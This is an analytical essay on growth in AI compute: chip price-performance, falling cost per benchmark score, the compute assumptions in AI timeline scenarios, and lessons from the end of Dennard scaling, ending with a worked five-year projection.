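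Much of this growth is simply more spending. In the table of quarterly sales, spending rose sevenfold between early 2023 and mid-2024 while performance per dollar rose by 6%. Buyers got about 7.6 times as much computing power per quarter, in a period when price-performance had almost stalled. In the year to the end of 2025 the balance was different:

1.56 (spending) × 1.80 (performance per dollar) = 2.8.

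Total capacity can therefore grow smoothly even if improvement in price-performance stops and starts. Spending happened to surge while chips were improving slowly, and its growth eased when Blackwell arrived.

### The cost of a given result

The steepest of these trends is the fall in the cost of using an AI system to reach a fixed score on a benchmark, a standard test of ability. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks fell about 13-fold a year. In early 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3 model. Less than 18 months later, a newer model reached the same score for $0.0004 a question.

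The rate of decline varies a good deal. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The decline is fastest just after a score is first reached, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of ability before competitors catch up.

Better chips explain only a small part of this, since a 49% yearly improvement in hardware accounts for about a sixth of a 13-fold fall, measured on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate the causes, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year for the models that offered the best value at the time. To remove the effect of shrinking profit margins, they looked at models that anyone can download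 and run, which sellers have to offer at close to cost. After also removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attributed about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms, a broad category that includes better training data. They used Rahman's hardware figure of 30% a year. With the newer 49%, the algorithmic part would be about 2.6-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the most capable models rose 3- to 18-fold a year over the same period, because those models were larger and generated more text while working out an answer.

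## What do AI scenarios assume about compute, and how much depends on it?

Most AI scenarios assume that chips will improve by roughly 25 to 40% a year and that spending on them will grow much faster. The rate of hardware improvement therefore has little effect on the timing of events expected within two or three years, but it can shift dates in the 2030s by several years, or by more than a decade if spending growth also slows.

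### Forecasts anchored to the brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI system comparable to the human brain, and when somebody could afford it. Cotra assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years, or grow 32% a year, until this growth levelled off later in the century. The rest of the progress had to come from higher spending and better algorithms. Cotra's median date for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution was 2050.

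In Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, the rate of hardware improvement depends on research effort, with diminishing returns, and AI gradually takes over some of the research. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Davidson's settings gave 2040 as the date for AI that can do almost everything people can. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson expected, and with newer data the model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

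Few of these models have an explicit ceiling. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* has one, but it applies to algorithmic progress. The rate of improvement falls towards zero as the total gain since 2023 nears a maximum, which Epoch took from an internal poll.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) used much of the same evidence to reach the opposite conclusion. It multiplied ten probabilities to get a 0.4% chance. The lowest, 16%, was the probability that an AI able to replace a human worker would cost less than $25 an hour to run.

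They estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. Renting enough H100s to match that would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour in 2023, so the cost had to fall by about five orders of magnitude. Performance per dollar had risen 2.1-fold in the three years between Nvidia's A100 and the H100, or about 27% a year. Another 15 years at that pace would improve it 38-fold, or only 1.6 orders of magnitude. They allowed for an improvement of anywhere from 10-fold to 100-fold.

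The end of Dennard scaling comes in when they split up the H100's gain in speed:

1.5 (transistor density) × 1.4 (clock frequency) × 1.5 (operations per transistor per cycle) ≈ 3.2.

They expected all three factors to grow more slowly, and were most confident about clock frequency, citing leakage and the 60-millivolt limit. Because of that limit, they gave transistors less than a 1% chance of becoming 100,000 times more energy-efficient within 20 years. If cheap human-level AI did arrive by 2043, they were almost certain the reason would be that it needed far less compute than a brain. They gave that at most a 20% chance.

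The forecast for clock frequency has held up so far. The H100 runs at up to 1.98 GHz, and the GB300, two years newer than the systems in the original comparison, runs at about 1.9 GHz. Price-performance rose about 2.5-fold from early 2023 to late 2025, mostly because of Blackwell, compared with the 1.9-fold rise implied by the forecast rate. But even growth of 40% a year for 15 years would give a factor of about 156, so nearly three of the five orders of magnitude would have to come from other sources.

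So the conclusion depends much more on the comparison with the brain than on transistors, and that comparison looks too pessimistic. If hardware improves 38-fold, algorithms have to cut the compute requirement by a factor of roughly 2,600. That would take a little over seven years at the threefold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues attributed to algorithms. But their figure describes the cost of matching scores that models had already reached, and it may not apply to abilities that no system has yet.

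### AI 2027 and its successors

In AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, companies automate their own research and build superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at nearly everything, by the end of 2027. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, worked out the compute behind it, converting every AI chip into an equivalent number of H100s. The world's stock grows from 10 million in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027:

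1.35 (performance per unit of chip area) × 1.65 (chip area produced) ≈ 2.25 times a year.

The 1.35 factor extends a historical trend measured by Epoch AI, which Dean checked against what was known of Nvidia's next chips. The 1.65 factor starts from Dean's expectation that factories for advanced packaging and fast memory would double their capacity each year, divided by 1.2 because the newer parts are harder to make. Dean estimates that the cost of one H100-equivalent falls from $50,000 in 2023 to $15,000 in 2027. That is also 35% more compute per dollar each year, though price is not one of the two factors.

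The leading company's share of the world's compute also grows 1.5-fold a year, so its own compute grows about 3.4-fold a year and reaches 40 times its starting level in about three years. If chips improved by 6% a year instead of 35%, the company would reach that level about nine months later. Dean expected a shortage of silicon wafers to cut growth in chip output from 65% to around 25% a year after 2027. The scenario's decisive events are over by then, and it has no branch in which the slowdown starts early.

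Dean's compute forecast has done well. The production figures in it imply growth of 2.2- to 2.5-fold a year, and *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds about 2.5-fold for the chips sold since 2024. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events overall are moving only 70 to 90% as fast as in AI 2027. A shortage of compute probably doesn't explain the slower pace.

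The project's later model gave a similar result. In December 2025 it put the arrival of a superhuman coder about five years later than the AI 2027 model had. Slower growth in compute and in the number of human researchers accounted for about one year of the difference. Expecting less help from AI in AI research added two years, treating experiments as a separate use of compute added one, and new estimates of other parameters added one.

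Since then the forecasts have moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August his median was November 2027, while Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. All three are conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland's 90th percentile is 2070.

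Non-hardware assumptions can move these dates much further. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points to a parameter in the AI Futures Model that sets whether each doubling in the length of task an AI can handle comes more easily than the last. Changing that parameter alone moves the model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

### Institutional scenarios

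Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI 2030* projects that compute, investment and power will continue to grow exponentially until 2030. It describes social causes, such as a change in investor sentiment, as the most credible reasons these trends might not hold. Epoch AI has also described two other constraints on growth. First, data centres that draw more than a gigawatt usually take years to build, and *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a figure of four to five years for one of Meta's. Second, training runs can't keep getting longer. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI expects them to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027.

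Other scenarios have a slowdown on their main path. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, from 2026, measures AI compute in gigawatts of power. It projects that growth will fall from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because extreme ultraviolet lithography machines are scarce. If the growth factor falls by the same proportion each year, compute grows about 12.5-fold over the five years, which takes it from 30 gigawatts today to about the scenario's figure of 370. Gigawatts don't capture gains in work per watt, so the number of operations would grow faster than power.

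The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects far less electricity use than the Europe 2031 scenario implies. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, it projects that use by all data centres will roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, and that use by AI-focused ones will triple, growing about 25% a year. Even at 60% of capacity, the 370 gigawatts in Europe 2031 would use around 1,900 terawatt-hours a year, twice the IEA's 2030 figure for all data centres worldwide. The two scenarios were written within months of each other, and it is unlikely that both are right about how much hardware people will install.

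| Work | Growth assumed | Basis | End date or ceiling | Slower branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 32% a year in compute per dollar | Long-run hardware trend | Levels off later in the century | Yes, a conservative variant |
| Davidson, 2023 | No fixed rate; depends on research effort | Model of research and its returns | Diminishing returns | Through adjustable settings |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | About 27% a year in compute per dollar | Nvidia's A100 and H100, longer GPU trend | 10- to 100-fold in 15 years | Lower end of the range |
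| Dean, 2025 | 35% a year in chip efficiency, 65% in output | Epoch's trend, suppliers' capacity | End of 2027, then 25% in output | No |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Existing trends continue | Review of each input | 2030 | Discusses reasons for one |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025 | Slower than in AI 2027 | Projected inputs of the leading company | Runs past 2050 | Slowing on the main path |
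| Europe 2031, 2026 | Power up 2.2-fold a year, falling to 1.25-fold | Supply chain limits | 2031 | Slowing on the main path |
| IEA, 2026 | AI-focused electricity use up about 25% a year | Energy and supply chain outlook | 2030 | Central projection among several |

### What a slower rate does to the dates

Most of the growth in AI supercomputer performance so far has come from higher spending. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months while their hardware cost doubled every year. Performance therefore grew 2.5 times a year while cost grew 2 times, so performance per dollar rose by only about 26% a year.

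If a scenario needs annual purchases of AI compute to grow about 100-fold in five years, spending growth of 70% a year and price-performance growth of 49% a year would be enough. Together they multiply the compute bought each year by 2.5, which matches the recent growth in chip sales. The table shows the results if price-performance instead grows by 37% a year, around the middle of the published estimates, or by 6%, the rate Epoch measured until mid-2024. Spending starts from $240 billion a year, the rate in the last quarter of 2025.

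| Growth in compute per dollar | Gain over five years | Spending growth needed to stay on schedule | Spending in year five | Time needed if spending still grows 70% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 7.3-fold | 70% a year | $3.4 trillion | 5.0 years |
| 37% | 4.8-fold | 85% a year | $5.2 trillion | 5.5 years |
| 6% | 1.3-fold | 139% a year | $18.7 trillion | 7.9 years |

A rate of 37% instead of 49% would delay a scenario by half a year, or require 50% more spending in year five to keep it on schedule. That error hardly matters next to the other uncertainties in a scenario. A fall to 6% would cause a delay of almost three years. Nobody could afford to prevent that delay, since the spending required is about a sixth of the world's economic output in 2025.

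But annual spending may stop growing at 70% well before it reaches $3.4 trillion. If spending grows by 20% a year from the start, the same 100-fold increase takes 8.0 years with price-performance growing at 49%, 9.3 years at 37% and 19.3 years at 6%. The fall from 49% to 6% therefore adds more than 11 years. Forecasters who treat slower spending growth and slower price-performance growth as separate risks will underestimate the delay if both occur.

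Spending on compute at the leading companies shows little sign of stalling for now. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

### Studies of a compute slowdown

These calculations estimate when a given amount of compute will be available, but a scenario also needs an estimate of what that compute can do. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) links the two using the time horizon, a measure developed by the AI evaluator METR. A system with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

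In their model the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and algorithms improve because researchers run experiments, which also take compute. If training and experiments grow at the same pace, then

growth of horizon = a × (1 + b) × growth of compute,

where growth means the rate on a logarithmic scale. Here a is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute, and b is the growth in algorithmic efficiency for each unit of growth in experimental compute. They put a at about 0.45 and use an earlier estimate of 0.95 for b, so the horizon grows almost as fast as compute. If compute growth halves, so does horizon growth. Allowing for human researchers as a separate input makes the fall about 45% instead of 50%.

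One test of whether a is constant compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which uses the same algorithms throughout. After an adjustment for how efficiently each model used its training compute, a single slope explained about 95% of the variation within families over four orders of magnitude in compute. However, the line flattened a little at the upper end, and two families are a small sample.

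OpenAI's own spending projections imply that compute growth will slow from about 2028. With those projections as the model's input, systems would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the slowdown would delay the same milestone by seven years. The delay is greater for longer tasks because systems still have more progress to make when the slowdown starts. If the flattening in the test is real, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

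All of this delay comes from spending, because they assume compute per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. If price-performance stalled, the delay would be longer. When price-performance growth falls from 49% to 6% in the example above, yearly compute growth drops from 2.5-fold to 1.8-fold, a 37% drop on a logarithmic scale. By their rule, the horizon would then double every 11 months instead of every seven.

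The main objection is that the model assumes AI researchers can't speed up progress on a fixed supply of compute. The AI Futures Project thinks they could, and in most of its simulations the majority of progress comes from software, which is partly why slower compute growth delayed its forecast by only a year. Recent data also fit the rule badly. The project estimates that the horizon has recently been doubling about every four months, although growth in compute sales has slowed since 2023. Kokotajlo's preferred explanation is that companies rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, which they can't keep doing once it takes up most of their training compute. If he is right, the speed-up is temporary and the rule may still hold in the long run.

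People have predicted a slowdown too early before. In 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warned that growth in AI's use of compute could not last long and might already be slowing, but the world's AI compute capacity has roughly tripled every year since. A more recent forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, argues that funding can't sustain the pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Without that success, the post argues, repeating this decade's growth in training compute would take until about 2050.

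Governments could also cause a delay on purpose. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a recommended scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. This ten-year delay is longer than any in the main results of Whitfill and colleagues.

### Error bands, and what they leave out

A forecaster can also attach error bands to a trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. They tried this on 53 technologies by making forecasts from past dates, and found that after rescaling, the errors for many technologies and horizons followed one distribution. In the simplest version, with independent shocks,

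variance of the error = σ² × (τ + τ² ÷ m),

where σ is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ the number of years ahead and m the number of past yearly changes. The first term is the sum of the future shocks. The second arises because a forecaster can only estimate the drift, and an error in the drift adds up year after year. It dominates when records are short: with three yearly changes to go on, a five-year band is a third wider than with ten.

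Clock frequency makes a good test. From 1991 to 2001 Intel's fastest mainstream desktop chips ran at 50, 66, 66, 100, 133, 200, 300, 450, 800, 1,500 and 2,000 MHz. The drift is 0.37 a year, or growth of 45%, and σ is 0.17. A forecaster in 2001 would have got these bands:

| Year | Central forecast (GHz) | 95% band (GHz) | Intel's fastest desktop chip (GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 6.0 | 2.8–13 | 3.8 |
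| 2010 | 55 | 11–280 | 3.9 |
| 2016 | 510 | 45–5,700 | 4.4 |

The upper edge of the 2016 band is more than 100 times the lower edge, yet the actual value is only a tenth of the lower edge. Under this method, a result that low has a chance of about one in 1,200. Farmer and Lafond also allow for shocks that carry over from one year to the next, which widens the band. With a fairly strong carry-over (a coefficient of 0.63), the lower edge for 2016 falls to about 20 GHz, which is still far too high. The roadmap's contributors, who had some engineering knowledge, forecast 28.8 GHz, which was much closer than the central forecast here.

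The band fails because the method assumes constant drift. It estimates σ from the scatter around a steady trend, and ten years of steady growth contain no information about voltage reaching its floor. Pooling 53 technologies helps only on average, since a band right for most of them can still be badly wrong for one close to a physical limit. Forecasting from production instead of time doesn't help much either. Wright's law ties cost to the total number of units ever made, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that its forecasts nearly always err in the same direction as those from a trend over time, and by a similar amount.

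So the risk of a trend break has to come from somewhere other than the scatter. The AI Futures Project offers a rule of thumb that a trend will go on for about as long as it has already lasted. One way to turn this into a probability is

chance of a break within τ years = τ ÷ (age of the trend + τ).

By 2001, clock frequencies had been rising for about 30 years, so a rule based only on a trend's age gives a one-in-three chance of a break by 2016. Epoch has traced the price-performance of AI chips back to the early 2010s, so the same rule gives that trend roughly a one-in-four chance of breaking within five years. The rule uses no physics or economics, so anyone who knows something about either should adjust its estimates.

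## Does the chip precedent carry over to AI compute?

The chip precedent carries over only in part. The end of Dennard scaling is a good reason to doubt smooth projections of price-performance, because recent gains came from a few sources and some of those are close to a limit. It is a much weaker reason to expect total AI compute to stall, since buyers can spend more even when chips stop improving.

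### The argument from precedent

Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Clock frequency rose for about 30 years because of a physical mechanism, Dennard scaling.
2. Engineers in the industry knew that this mechanism had a limit.
3. The industry kept publishing projections that ignored the limit.
4. Trends in AI compute also depend on mechanisms with known limits.
5. So smooth projections of AI compute deserve less trust than their past accuracy suggests.

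Dennard scaling supplied only about half of the growth in clock speed. Shorter pipeline stages supplied the rest, and both sources ran out within a few years of each other. Having two sources doesn't make a trend safer if both are near their limits. The 2021 essay *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, which is otherwise optimistic about chips, similarly concludes from the episode that exponential trends based on physical scaling "can end abruptly".

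Engineers did know about the power limit, and Gargini dates its prediction to 1989 or earlier. But the industry had already passed an earlier predicted limit. In 1971 Carver Mead of Caltech calculated that tunnelling would make the gate insulator too leaky for many uses at a thickness of about 5 nm, and Intel later thinned it to 1.2 nm before changing the material. People who heard about a physical limit in 2001 therefore had some reason not to take it seriously.

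This knowledge was also public, so the precedent doesn't depend on insiders hiding anything. That matters for AI because outsiders often assume that company staff know better. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argued in *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024) that insiders are at most a few months ahead of everyone else and have commercial reasons to slant their forecasts.

The roadmaps' clock forecasts ignored the power limit until 2007, although the same volumes contained warnings about heat. AI forecasters write about limits more openly, and several scenarios include a slowdown on their main path. But a limit has to change the forecast number to count. Dean's figure of 35% a year extends a past trend, and Whitfill and colleagues let spending slow but hold the growth of price-performance constant. Both resemble the 2001 roadmap in that respect.

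The argument is weakest when applied to AI compute, because the term covers both a physical quantity and a budget. Price-performance depends on mechanisms with known limits, most clearly number formats. Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, goes further and argues that graphics processors are running out of room to improve. Spending depends on no comparable mechanism. The conclusion therefore holds for price-performance, but extending it to total compute requires a separate argument.

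### Objections to the argument

Using transistor density as the precedent leads to the opposite lesson. The 2021 essay plots 50 years of leading chips and finds that density doubled every 2.5 years with very little deviation, despite regular announcements that transistors had stopped shrinking. Gargini, who led the roadmaps, writes that the industry met every technical goal the roadmap set in 1998. His claim that new materials and structures arrived on schedule is generous, since transistors with gates on several sides came about four years late, but the record on density is still good.

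The chip precedent supports AI compute forecasts less well than it did when the essay appeared. The essay extrapolated from the IRDS to about a billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028, 20 times the density of GPUs at the time. Nvidia's GB300 has about 130 million per square millimetre. *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a follow-up by the same author, reports that the IRDS has moved the 8 nm half-pitch from 2028 to 2033. Density also matters less to AI than it used to. Transistors per dollar accounted for only about 10% a year of the recent growth in AI price-performance, so even if the roadmap had always been right about density, it would support only a small part of the projection.

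A better objection is that computing per dollar survived the end of Dennard scaling because designers found substitutes. Gargini calls multicore chips a palliative, but he credits specialised chips with bringing performance growth back close to its historical rate. In his interview with Muehlhauser, DeBenedictis listed ten further routes to cheaper computing, including more parallelism, better algorithms, optical connections and devices that aren't transistors. He guessed that each would be worth 10 to 100 times. With an average of one and a half orders of magnitude each, the total is

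(10^1.5)^10 = 10^15,

compared with the 10^12 that he credits to shrinking between 1965 and 2020.

That sum is too optimistic because it treats the routes as independent. Several are kinds of specialisation, and the same overhead can only be removed once. Some routes will also fail. The 2021 essay relied on a long list of candidates to replace DRAM, and four years later its author admitted having overestimated "how much help it is to have ten prospective solutions to one problem". By then there was little news of most of the new memory technologies, while ordinary DRAM had improved slightly faster than the author expected.

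The room left for substitutes in AI chips is disputed. *Research POV* (2025), published by Together AI, a company that rents out AI chips, summarises a reply to the pessimists by the company's vice-president Dan Fu. Fu argues that developers vastly underuse existing chips and that designing software and hardware together will bring another tenfold gain. The test runs that Epoch AI analysed suggest a smaller gain from better use alone. They reached about 65% of peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak memory speed, so perfect use would make a chip 1.5 times as fast where arithmetic is the bottleneck and 3.3 times as fast where memory is. The rest of a tenfold gain would have to come from other changes, such as using fewer bits per number or designing models around the chip.

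Then there is money. AI compute has grown mostly because companies spend more, and no law of transistors governs a budget. How far this is true depends on what one counts. On a logarithmic scale,

share due to spending = ln(growth in spending) ÷ ln(growth in compute).

The first row below uses the training growth rates from Epoch AI's trends page. The spending figure in the second row is compute growth divided by price-performance growth.

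| | Growth in compute per year | Growth in spending per year | Share due to spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training leading language models, since 2020 | 5-fold | 3.5-fold | 78% |
| All AI chips sold, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold | 56% |
| All AI chips sold, year to the end of 2025 | 2.8-fold | 1.6-fold | 43% |

So the objection holds for training runs, but only barely for chips in general. In 2025, when buyers moved to Blackwell, better chips contributed more than extra spending did.

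Budgets have limits too. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to a project's lead time, which would move the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. But nobody can calculate a ceiling for spending the way Taur calculated one for leakage, because the ceiling depends on what investors expect to earn, so a break in spending is harder to foresee than the break in clock speed was.

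The last objection is that the AI industry has no shared roadmap, so it can't repeat a committee's mistake. But a roadmap can also help an industry meet its forecasts. Mollick (2006) describes how predictions based on Moore's law became production goals, which then seemed to confirm the law. By Gargini's account, Gordon Moore was asking by 1991 what the industry would do about the vanishing gate insulator, but nobody acted until the international roadmap set out the problem in 1998. SEMATECH then declined to build prototypes and instead paid IMEC, a Belgian research centre, $12 million under a three-year contract to build them. Gargini may overrate the roadmap's part in this, but if he is even partly right, an industry without one will be slower to start on problems that no single company is responsible for.

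Vendors do publish schedules. Nvidia announced in 2025 that a generation called Feynman would follow Rubin in 2028. But such a schedule comes from one company, which also uses it to sell chips.

Even without a committee, one number can spread across AI compute forecasts. Dean took the growth rate of chip efficiency from Epoch AI, and Gundlach and colleagues took their hardware correction from Rahman, who also uses Epoch's data. An error in that data would reach many scenarios, much as an over-optimistic headline value reached every chapter of a roadmap. No supplier builds a factory to meet Epoch's trend line, so publishing the forecast does little to make it come true.

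### Reference classes or mechanisms?

Long-run trends in clock frequency, transistor density and DRAM prices suggest three different futures for AI compute. *Scaling laws and likely limits to AI* mentions that sceptics also cite aircraft speeds, which stopped rising in the 1970s. Forecasters have to decide which of these precedents applies, or reason instead from how the chips work.

Muehlhauser's *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) is about the choice between an outside view and an inside view, and one of its main examples is the speed of a single processor core. A forecaster who takes an outside view ignores the details and looks at how similar things have behaved. Serial speed had kept growing for decades through several changes of hardware, so this forecaster would expect it to probably keep growing through the next one. A forecaster who takes an inside view works from the mechanism,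 and would expect heat to become an obstacle around 2005 because energy per operation was falling more slowly than operations per second were rising.

Muehlhauser advises using an outside view when the reference class has a similar causal structure to the case, and an inside view when the mechanism is well understood and few similar cases exist. He puts serial speed in the second group and asks for an "intensely informed" inside view.

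When neither condition holds, people disagree. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at Muehlhauser's institute, objects that everyone who takes an outside view picks a different reference class and gets a different answer, which Muehlhauser calls reference class tennis. Yudkowsky recommends a weak inside view that yields only loose, qualitative conclusions. The economist Robin Hanson prefers categories that have already proved useful on nearby problems, because anyone can invent a new mechanism.

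A reader of the essay objected that the example seems to rely on hindsight. The reader wrote that the inside view deserves credit only if nearly all the experts who used it predicted the breakdown, and had not predicted it earlier and been wrong. The chip record fails the first test. Gelsinger understood the power problem in 2001 and still forecast 20 to 30 GHz. The record is mixed on the second test, given what happened to Mead's limit.

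Another reader remembered the limit on clock speed as obvious. Light travels only 15 cm during one cycle of a 2 GHz clock, so the reader reasoned that a chip one or two centimetres wide could never go beyond single-digit gigahertz. The conclusion was correct, but the reasoning was mostly wrong, because heat limited clock speeds first. People can be right about a limit by luck, so a forecaster who scores only the conclusions will learn to trust the wrong reasoning.

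Even so, partial knowledge of the mechanism made forecasts much more accurate. The fastest chip on sale in 2016 ran at 5.5 GHz. Extending the trend line for Intel's desktop chips to that year gave 510 GHz. The 2001 roadmap edition, which allowed for the limit on pipelines, gave 28.8 GHz. The 2007 edition, which added a limit on power and had six more years of data, gave 9.2 GHz.

Muehlhauser proposes combining several outside views, weighted by relevance, and then adjusting the result with an inside view. He also suggests writing "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there was a choice. For technology in general, a steady exponential trend over time is a decent default. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested several formulas on past data and found that such a trend forecasts almost as well as Wright's law, with errors that grow with the forecast horizon.

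According to the discussion under the essay, standard Bayesian model averaging assumes that exactly one model is true, and it often does worse than methods that allow a mixture. AI compute is a mixture, the product of spending, transistors per dollar, circuit design and number formats, and each of these can have its own reference class and its own limit. If forecasters first split AI compute into these factors, they avoid much of the disagreement over whether it "is like" clock speed or density.

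### Rules for scenario builders

A forecast of AI compute needs to name its exact metric. The 2001 roadmap was right about the half-pitch of memory chips in 2010 but wrong about clock frequency by a factor of 2.2, so a reader could say that it got "Moore's law" right or wrong. Between Nvidia's P100 and GB300, performance per dollar grew by 5% to 70% a year, depending on which operations one counts. Gundlach and colleagues tracked yet another metric, the price of achieving a fixed benchmark score.

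A compute forecast should list every mechanism that drives its metric, along with the limit of each. The 2001 clock formula left out power, so the design group's warning about heat could not lower the forecast. A limit that appears only in the text around a model likewise cannot change the model's forecast.

AI compute forecasts should label targets to distinguish them from predictions. Defenders of the old clock-speed figures say they were targets, and nobody can now tell which contributors expected the industry to reach them. The IRDS half-pitch for 2028 and Nvidia's plans for Feynman should be listed in a separate column from a forecaster's own predictions.

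Forecasters should keep publishing a scenario that assumes no new invention. The "without innovation" curve on Kahng's slides was almost exactly right in 2008, but it never made it into the official tables. DeBenedictis did better in 2014, when he forecast that known methods would cut the energy of a logic operation about 5-fold before reaching a plateau, and that a new approach might add another factor of 5 by 2030. He expected the public to be counting on a roughly 1,000-fold improvement.

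*Three Scenarios for the Evolution of Exascale Computing* (R&D World, 2015) describes three futures for supercomputers and what each would need. The most convenient one needed a new switch that works at a much lower voltage, which would have sped up existing software with few changes. Many people considered this switch inevitable, though no laboratory had shown an obvious candidate. The other two relied on stacking chips and on specialised circuits, and required rewriting software. Eleven years later nobody sells the new switch, so a plan that depended on it would have failed. Progress has come from specialised circuits and from memory stacked close to the processor.

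When a substitute does replace a stalled trend, some workloads benefit much more than others. Running on eight cores gave logistic regression a 6.5-fold gain but ARIMA almost none. DeBenedictis noted that if a specialised chip lacks a function the user needs, the user has no recourse. Neural networks have benefited from these substitutes for 15 years, but other kinds of AI work may not. For example, a model limited by memory access gains little from more arithmetic capacity.

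Forecasts should also allow for slow years and jumps. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, chips bought in 2024 offered 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more than those bought in 2024. Neither gain was close to the 49% trend. Someone who checks a smooth forecast after 12 months will probably conclude that the trend has broken or accelerated, and may revise the forecast in the wrong direction, as the roadmap's contributors did in 2001.

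### A five-year projection, worked through

Suppose a scenario assumes that AI compute per dollar will grow 49% a year from the end of 2025 to the end of 2030, a 7.3-fold increase overall.

Part of the 49% comes from the GB300's extra capacity for 4-bit numbers, so a cleaner metric is peak 16-bit operations per second per 2025 dollar of purchase price, averaged over all AI chips sold in a quarter. This has grown about 40% a year since 2023, a rate that would give a 5.4-fold increase over five years. Gains from using fewer bits can be added separately.

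The next step is to split the 5.4 by mechanism. The past pace in this table is the pace from the P100 to the GB300.

| Mechanism | Five-year gain at the past pace | Limit | Five-year gain without new inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per dollar | 1.6 | Slower shrinking, rising cost per area | 1.6 |
| Operations per cycle per transistor | 2.7 | Less overhead left to remove | 1.0 |
| Clock frequency | 1.25 | Heat; no rise since the H100 | 1.0 |
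| All three | 5.4 | | 1.6 |

The right-hand column shows the "no new invention" branch. It is slightly pessimistic because designers could still give existing circuits a larger share of the chip, but slightly optimistic in assuming that transistors per dollar keep growing at the same rate.

Price also belongs in the list. If Nvidia's gross margin fell from 70% to 50%, a chip that costs $30 to make would sell for $60 instead of $100, and each dollar would buy 1.67 times as much compute. Combined with the gain in the no-invention branch, this gives 2.7 times as much compute per dollar. This margin cut can happen only once, and it would do little for Google, which already gets its own chips at close to cost.

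For the timing, a smooth rate is the wrong shape. Scored on 16-bit speed, Epoch's figures rose about 1.9-fold between the third quarter of 2024 and the end of 2025, while buyers switched to Blackwell. Before that they rose by about 6% a year. If n of the next five years bring a switch of that size and the others are flat,

five-year gain = 1.9ⁿ × 1.06^(5 − n).

| Branch | What it assumes | Gain in five years | Growth per year |
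|---|---|---|---|
| Original projection | 49% every year | 7.3 | 49% |
| High | Three switches as large as Blackwell | 7.7 | 50% |
| Main | Two switches | 4.3 | 34% |
| Low | One switch | 2.4 | 19% |
| No new invention, lower margins | Cheaper transistors, one price cut | 2.7 | 22% |
| No new invention | Cheaper transistors only | 1.6 | 10% |

The original projection therefore needs almost three gains the size of Blackwell's in five years. Two is a more natural assumption, because Rubin is already shipping and Nvidia has scheduled Feynman for 2028. Nvidia could miss that target, so the table keeps the branch with only one switch. The main branch is also close to the 30 to 32% a year that Epoch AI and Rahman found over longer periods, which is some reassurance because the two estimates come from different methods.

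Developers who still use 16-bit numbers and can move to 4-bit ones gain more than the main branch projects. Switching immediately gives them up to a sixfold gain on a GB300. Even with no new invention, they end up with nearly 10 times as much useful speed per dollar, which is more than the original projection. Developers who already work in 4 bits gain nothing extra. A scenario in which AI companies mostly run finished models should therefore assume larger gains than a scenario about training, where low-precision formats have spread slowly.

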